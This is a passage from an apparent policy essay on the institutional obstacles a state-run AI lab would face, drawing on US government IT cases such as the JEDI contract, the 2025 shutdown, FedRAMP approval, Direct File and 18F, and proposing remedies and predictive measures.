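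The Pentagon's JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion, would have given the armed forces cloud computing from a single supplier. The Pentagon invited bids in July 2018, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. *The Department of Defense’s JEDI Cloud*, a report for Congress, says Oracle protested before there was a winner and lost, first at GAO and then in court in July 2019. Microsoft won the contract that October, and Amazon challenged the award. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, which had never delivered anything. An official told Federal News Network that a single supplier might have met the department's needs a year or two earlier but no longer did.

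A lab that bought its chips under these rules would run the same risk, because each of the few possible suppliers would have billions of dollars at stake. At the pace Epoch AI measured from 2019, the leading AI supercomputers become about 16 times as fast in three years, so a cluster specified at the start of such a dispute would be out of date by the end.

JEDI was an extreme case, partly because the Pentagon insisted on one winner. Companies filed 1,688 protests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025), and GAO decided every one within 100 days (GAO 2025). GAO ruled on the merits of 380 and upheld only 53. But 52% of protesters got some relief, often because the agency corrected itself before GAO ruled, which means that many companies had identified real faults.

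Congress has tried to discourage weak bid protests through its 2026 defence act, which makes some losing protesters pay. However, *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (Washington Technology, 2025), written by lawyers whose firm advises government contractors, reports no wave of frivolous cases. A modest penalty would hardly deter a chipmaker that had lost a billion-dollar order. Letting a contractor do the buying, as the national laboratories do, would help more, because GAO generally does not hear protests about a contractor's own purchases. The lab would then need some other check on favouritism, such as an audit after each purchase.

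### Annual budgets and shutdowns

Most US agencies need new money from Congress every year. If the money runs out before Congress agrees on more, they have to stop all but their most essential work.

The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 lasted 43 days. *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* (Zhang, 2025) reports that agencies paused most of the basic research done by their own staff. NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to send home about 80% of their employees. The White House also used the shutdown to lay people off. At the Commerce Department, which houses the American AI testing centre, the layoffs numbered about 600 according to a government filing, though an official told Axios the figure was closer to 440. A judge temporarily blocked the firings, but Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported fears that the department would lose the knowledge it needed for its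 AI work.

The economy recovers most of what it loses in a government shutdown once spending resumes. Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* cites an estimate that a six-week shutdown would cause $11 billion in lasting losses, a tiny share of national output. But a state-run lab that closed for six weeks would not recover the time it lost to private competitors.

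Shutdowns have also become more frequent. There were two more in 2026. One lasted a few days, and the other closed only the Department of Homeland Security, from February 14 to April 30. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that funding would run out again on December 11 unless Congress acted.

The usual alternative to a shutdown would also hurt a lab. Congress has not passed all its spending bills on time for decades (Milliken, 2025, *Policy primer*), so it normally extends the previous year's funding for some months. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Under such an extension, a public lab planning the same increase would have to start the year at 56% of its intended rate of spending. In late 2026, legislators were discussing an extension until February or March.

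Two funding arrangements already reduce the problem. During the 2025 shutdown, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could keep paying for semiconductor research with money from a separate law, the CHIPS and Science Act. Contractor-operated laboratories also receive their money in large instalments, so they can keep working through a funding gap. That protection is limited. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of nuclear weapons, sent home 1,400 of its own employees that October and could pay its contractors only until the end of the month, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025). Congress could remove most of the risk by giving a lab several years' money at once, as it did with semiconductors.

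### Security approval of new software

Before a US agency can run a new system, an official has to formally accept its security risks and grant an "authority to operate". The applicant first documents the security controls, and assessors test them. Hannah Hunt, who has been through the process in several of the armed services, writes that troops often wait months or years for software they need (*The Pentagon’s software approval process is broken. Here’s how to fix it*, 2025).

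The process would suit an AI lab badly because researchers change their own code daily and rely on open-source packages that other people update constantly. The machines that trained Apertus kept crashing because they lacked one Linux update, at a centre with far lighter rules than the Pentagon's.

This is also the condition that governments have recently changed the most. In mid-2024, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for agencies, took over a year on average to approve a service. By August 2025, the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, had cut this to about five weeks and had approved more than twice as many services as in the whole previous year (GSA, 2025). It sped up approvals mainly by cutting paperwork and automating checks.

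These are the agency's own figures, and they may leave out the slowest part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that reformers of military software approval had barely changed the first half of the process, where new suppliers lose the most time. If the agency starts counting only when an application is complete, its figures would exclude that time.

For a lab, the best remedy is probably to approve the whole research environment once, separate it from other government networks and let staff change what runs inside it. The state could then apply strict checks where a mistake would do the most harm, such as anywhere someone could copy a model's parameters.

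### Oversight that notices failure more than delay

Ministers, auditors and journalists can easily see a crashed website or a biased contract award, but they rarely see the research a team would have done if it hadn't waited three months for permission. They will therefore blame an official for a failure but not for a late start, so a sensible official asks for another review.

JEDI fits this description. While the contract was in dispute, the Pentagon's inspector general published a 313-page review of how officials had handled it. The inspector general found ethical violations but judged the choice of a single supplier fair, according to CIO Dive. The project still ended without delivering anything. This case is only suggestive, because investigating misconduct was the inspector general's job and the review did not cause the legal challenges. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the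 evidence for budgets or purchasing.

Some auditors count lost time as well as lost money. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), for example, treats both the decades and the money lost on weapons programmes as waste. But an AI lab could stop being competitive before a retrospective audit began. The delays below come from government IT and budgets. The growth figures assume that leading AI supercomputers double in performance every nine months, as Epoch AI found, and that models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found.

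| Delay | Leading supercomputers meanwhile grow by a factor of | The best models' time horizon grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days (FedRAMP approval in 2025) | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| 43 days (the 2025 shutdown) | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| 100 days (GAO's limit for deciding a protest) | 1.29 | 1.88 |
| One year (less than FedRAMP's old average) | 2.5 | 10 |

Few of these delays would stop a whole lab. For example, a protest over the purchase of new chips leaves the old ones running. But a lab could suffer several delays in the same year, and nobody would report the total unless it was someone's job to add them up.

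Legislators could give reviewers a deadline, as they gave GAO for bid protests, and let work go ahead if the reviewers missed it. Automatic approval would be reckless for releasing a dangerous model but reasonable for most experiments. Legislators could also require the lab to publish how far its best model trails its rivals' best, which would make slowness about as visible as failure.

### The gap between policymakers and builders

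HealthCare.gov's programmers lost time because officials were still changing the rules in 2013. A milder version of the problem affected Direct File, a free tax-filing website that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran in 2024 and 2025. Its team wanted to fill in people's returns with information the IRS already held. The site began importing wage statements on January 31, 2025, but did not add statements of bank interest until April 3, 12 days before the filing deadline. The tax inspector general's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026) notes that many such forms don't have to reach the IRS until after most people start filing. The programmers could not change those due dates because only Congress had that power.

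A state-run AI lab would avoid some of this, because its staff would design the models as well as build them. But politicians would still set its mission, budget and perhaps release dates. Politicians who don't follow the research can't easily tell whether a goal is two months away or impossible, and researchers may be reluctant to tell them. A fixed schedule left the Apertus team too little time to find the right learning rate, even though the people in charge understood the work.

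The remedy is mostly organisational. The law could define the lab's purpose in general terms, and the lab's technical head could choose the research and set the schedule within a fixed budget. The government would need to appoint a few people with recent research experience to the lab's board, because otherwise it could not tell a good reason for changing plans from a bad one.

### Political reversal: Direct File and 18F

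Direct File is a good example of why to judge a team's competence separately from its political fate. Congress paid for a study of the idea in 2022. In 2024 the IRS tried the service in 12 states, then declared it permanent and extended it to 25. Most of the figures in this table come from TIGTA. The survey results come from Government Executive (2025), and the figures on accepted returns come from the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025).

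| | 2024 pilot | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People eligible (estimate) | 19 million | 32 million |
| People registered | 423,000 | 751,000 |
| Returns accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Share of submissions rejected | 27% | 12% |
| Surveyed users who rated it "excellent" or "above average" | 90% | 94% |

The service had a good second year by the usual standards of government IT. Usage doubled in a year, the rejection rate fell by more than half, and in 2025 staff answered 96% of requests for live help within two minutes. But the survey left out people who gave up, and 59% of those who registered never filed through the service, some because they turned out to be ineligible.

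In January 2025 the incoming Treasury secretary said that Direct File would stay for that filing season. By mid-March the team had orders to stop development, and in October the Treasury suspended the service. It argued that Direct File handled less than 0.5% of all returns, at a cost of at least $138 each. Free File, an older partnership with software companies, handled 2.7 million returns at little cost to the government.

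These points about value for money are fair, but they don't show that the team failed. In Direct File's second year, 0.9% of eligible people used it, compared with only 2.8% for Free File more than 20 years after that program began. Direct File's managers blamed low use partly on a lack of outreach and on news reports in February that the service was already gone. *Direct File usage and cost levels*, by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, adds that the new administration largely dropped plans to promote the service. The government may therefore have helped cause the low use that it later cited to justify closing Direct File.

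The technology team 18F, which helped the IRS create Direct File, also closed in 2025. It had worked inside the General Services Administration since 2014 and completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and several other public bodies in its first ten years, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). Inspectors had criticised it in several audits. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reported that a director emailed its roughly 90 staff at 1 a.m. on a Saturday to tell them their work was "non-critical".

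A state-run AI lab would be at least as exposed to political reversal, because it would be expensive, famous and controversial. The American AI testing centre has already had this problem. Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as its director, and Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The resignation of the next director, Chris Fall, is weaker evidence, because an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Reversal is not inevitable, though, since Labour governments have kept Britain's AI Security Institute, which a Conservative government founded.

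In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the American centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it couldn't guarantee that the centre would keep its staff. NSF has existed by statute since 1950, yet it lost about a third of its staff after the start of 2025 and went without a confirmed director from April 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics. Long-term funding, fixed terms for directors and a source of income outside the annual budget would protect a lab better.

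Protections that make it hard for ministers to close a lab also make it hard for them to correct it, and the lab might pursue the wrong approach for years, as ICOT did. Voters also have a good claim to control an organisation that builds very powerful technology. A reasonable compromise would let a new government change the lab's mission or leaders openly, through the legislature, but not halt its work overnight by email.

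### Lessons that make a state-run lab look too difficult

Some common causes of IT failure would hardly affect an AI lab.

The law often dictates what a public service must do, even when this makes the software worse. Direct File could not import a spouse's tax forms on a joint return because the law protects each person's tax information separately. A lab would also have to obey privacy and copyright law, but no law dictates how a model should learn. Apertus's weakness seems to come less from its strict data rules than from its team's lack of experiments. This lesson would carry over if legislators set detailed requirements for the model, such as which sources it must treat as reliable.

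New public services also have to exchange data with older systems that their builders don't control. TIGTA could not check 18,169 of the wage statements that Direct File imported, because a separate IRS database had failed to record them. A new lab could choose nearly all its own software. It would have to connect to older systems only if the government wanted it to train models on official records or run them inside agencies, and another team could do most of the work of connecting them.

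Many government services have to open to everyone at once, whereas a lab can release a model in stages. Government services can sometimes do this too, as Direct File did by starting with simple tax returns in 12 states. A state lab could still end up releasing a model to everyone at once if a minister wanted a dramatic national launch.

Cost overrun is also a misleading measure of success. TIGTA found that Direct File had spent $16.2 million by the end of May 2025, about 26% of the $61.2 million estimated for the fiscal year. Much of the saving came from the order to stop work, and the spending figure excludes some support costs. Measured by the ratio of spending to estimated cost, a good project cancelled early does better than one finished on budget. The ratio would be even less informative for a lab, which should often abandon one plan to pay for a better one.

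### Lessons that make a state-run lab look too easy

Direct File and 18F are decent evidence that governments can build good websites when they hire good people and let them work in small teams. They are weaker evidence about a frontier lab, which has to find new methods and keep up with its rivals. Companies had sold tax software for decades before the IRS built Direct File, and the tax code determined the right answer for each return. Direct File had commercial rivals but didn't have to outperform them, because it was free and only needed to work well for people with simple taxes.

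The projects were also small. If 18F had about 90 people throughout its first decade, each of its 455 projects took about two person-years on average. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 18F was larger at times. The leading AI companies coordinate thousands of people on a few models, and a government could have many excellent small teams and still be unable to do that.

Rescues like the one at HealthCare.gov also make governments look more capable than they are. A government can give that much attention to only a few projects at a time, and seldom for more than a few months. People also tend to hear about the rescues that worked. The U.S. Digital Service was meant to make the emergency method permanent. It lasted more than ten years, but in January 2025 President Trump renamed it the U.S. DOGE Service and redirected it towards his cost-cutting drive.

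### The lessons sorted by cause

| Cause or pattern in government IT | Would it affect a state-run AI lab? | Remedy or correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bid protests and purchasing rules | Yes, if the lab buys as an ordinary agency | Let a contractor or state-owned company buy, and audit afterwards |
| Annual budgets and shutdowns | Yes, unless it has other money | Several years' funding at once |
| Security approval of new software | Yes, under ordinary agency rules | Approve the research environment once |
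| Oversight that overlooks delay | Probably | Deadlines for reviewers, published comparisons with rivals |
| Gap between policymakers and builders | Partly | Technical head controls the research plan, experts on the board |
| Political reversal | Yes, perhaps more than for a website | Fixed terms, independent income, changes only through the legislature |
| Requirements fixed by statute | Hardly, unless legislators specify the model | Keep the legal mandate general |
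| Links to old systems | Hardly | Leave work inside agencies to another team |
| Duty to serve everyone on day one | No, unless ministers demand it | Release in stages |
| Cost overrun as the measure of success | It would misjudge the lab | Set an overall budget and compare models |
| Success of small digital teams | Only partly relevant | Look for success at large-scale research |
| Emergency rescues | Little evidence of lasting ability | Check performance several years later |

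Most of the causes that carry over come from the rules for ordinary agencies, so giving a lab a different legal form could remove or weaken them. The remedies would be hard to obtain because each would require legislators or ministers to give up some control over a very expensive organisation, and Wilson doubted that democratic politics would often allow that.

### Measures that would predict better

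A forecaster could skip much of this argument by measuring the abilities a lab needs most. Five measures would be especially useful:

| Measure | Why it matters | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Days from a decision to buy compute until researchers can use it | Combines funding, purchasing, construction and approval | Dates for many large clusters, but with inconsistent starting points |
| Share of research offers accepted | Tests whether the lab can attract the people it wants | Employers can calculate it from their hiring records |
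| Share of researchers still there after a year | Shows whether tacit knowledge stays | Broader staff losses at some public bodies, including AWE |
| Time to move compute from one project to another | Shows how quickly the lab can follow a good result | Application rules for public supercomputers, and their job logs |
| Model quality at equal compute | Measures the skill of the whole team | Good data for open models, little for the newest private ones |

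The first would need a strict definition, because the 22 months for Isambard-AI start when its site was announced, while the 122 days for Colossus cover only construction. A fair count would start when someone with the authority to spend the money approves the project, and stop when researchers can run a job on most of the machine.

Staffing figures exist for some public bodies, but they usually cover the wrong people. NIST lost more than 700 jobs after the start of 2025, including 89 at a laboratory that tests the government's encryption, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Such totals combine researchers with other staff, and resignations with cuts. For a state-run AI lab, it would be more useful to know how many of its top-choice researchers accepted job offers and whether they stayed.

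The public record already shows a wide range in how quickly compute can be moved. INCITE has a wait of about half a year, while the Swiss centre could lend the Apertus team extra chips near a deadline.

Model quality at equal compute is the closest of the five to what a government would want to know. Apertus 70B scored 65.2% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.1 models scored 63.4% with 8 billion parameters and 75.9% with 70 billion. Meta's larger model used about 8.75 times as much compute as its smaller one. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, Meta could have matched Apertus 70B with about 8.75^(1.8/12.5), or 1.4, times the compute of its smaller model, roughly a sixth of what the Swiss used. This estimate is crude because it relies on two models and one mostly English test, which puts Apertus at a disadvantage because it covers many languages. But repeating the calculation for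 each new public model would show whether the team was catching up.

Nobody has yet shown that these measures predict better than the IT record, although they are much closer to the work of a research lab. Meta had money, chips and famous recruits and still did not take the lead. Managers could also game a measure they knew outsiders were watching, for example by buying a poor cluster quickly or making offers only to people who were sure to accept.

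Researchers could test the first four measures by recording them for existing AI developers, public and private, and comparing them with the quality of each developer's next model. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 20 developers. For a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85. There are roughly enough serious developers today for a study to confirm a strong predictor, but it would probably miss a weak one.
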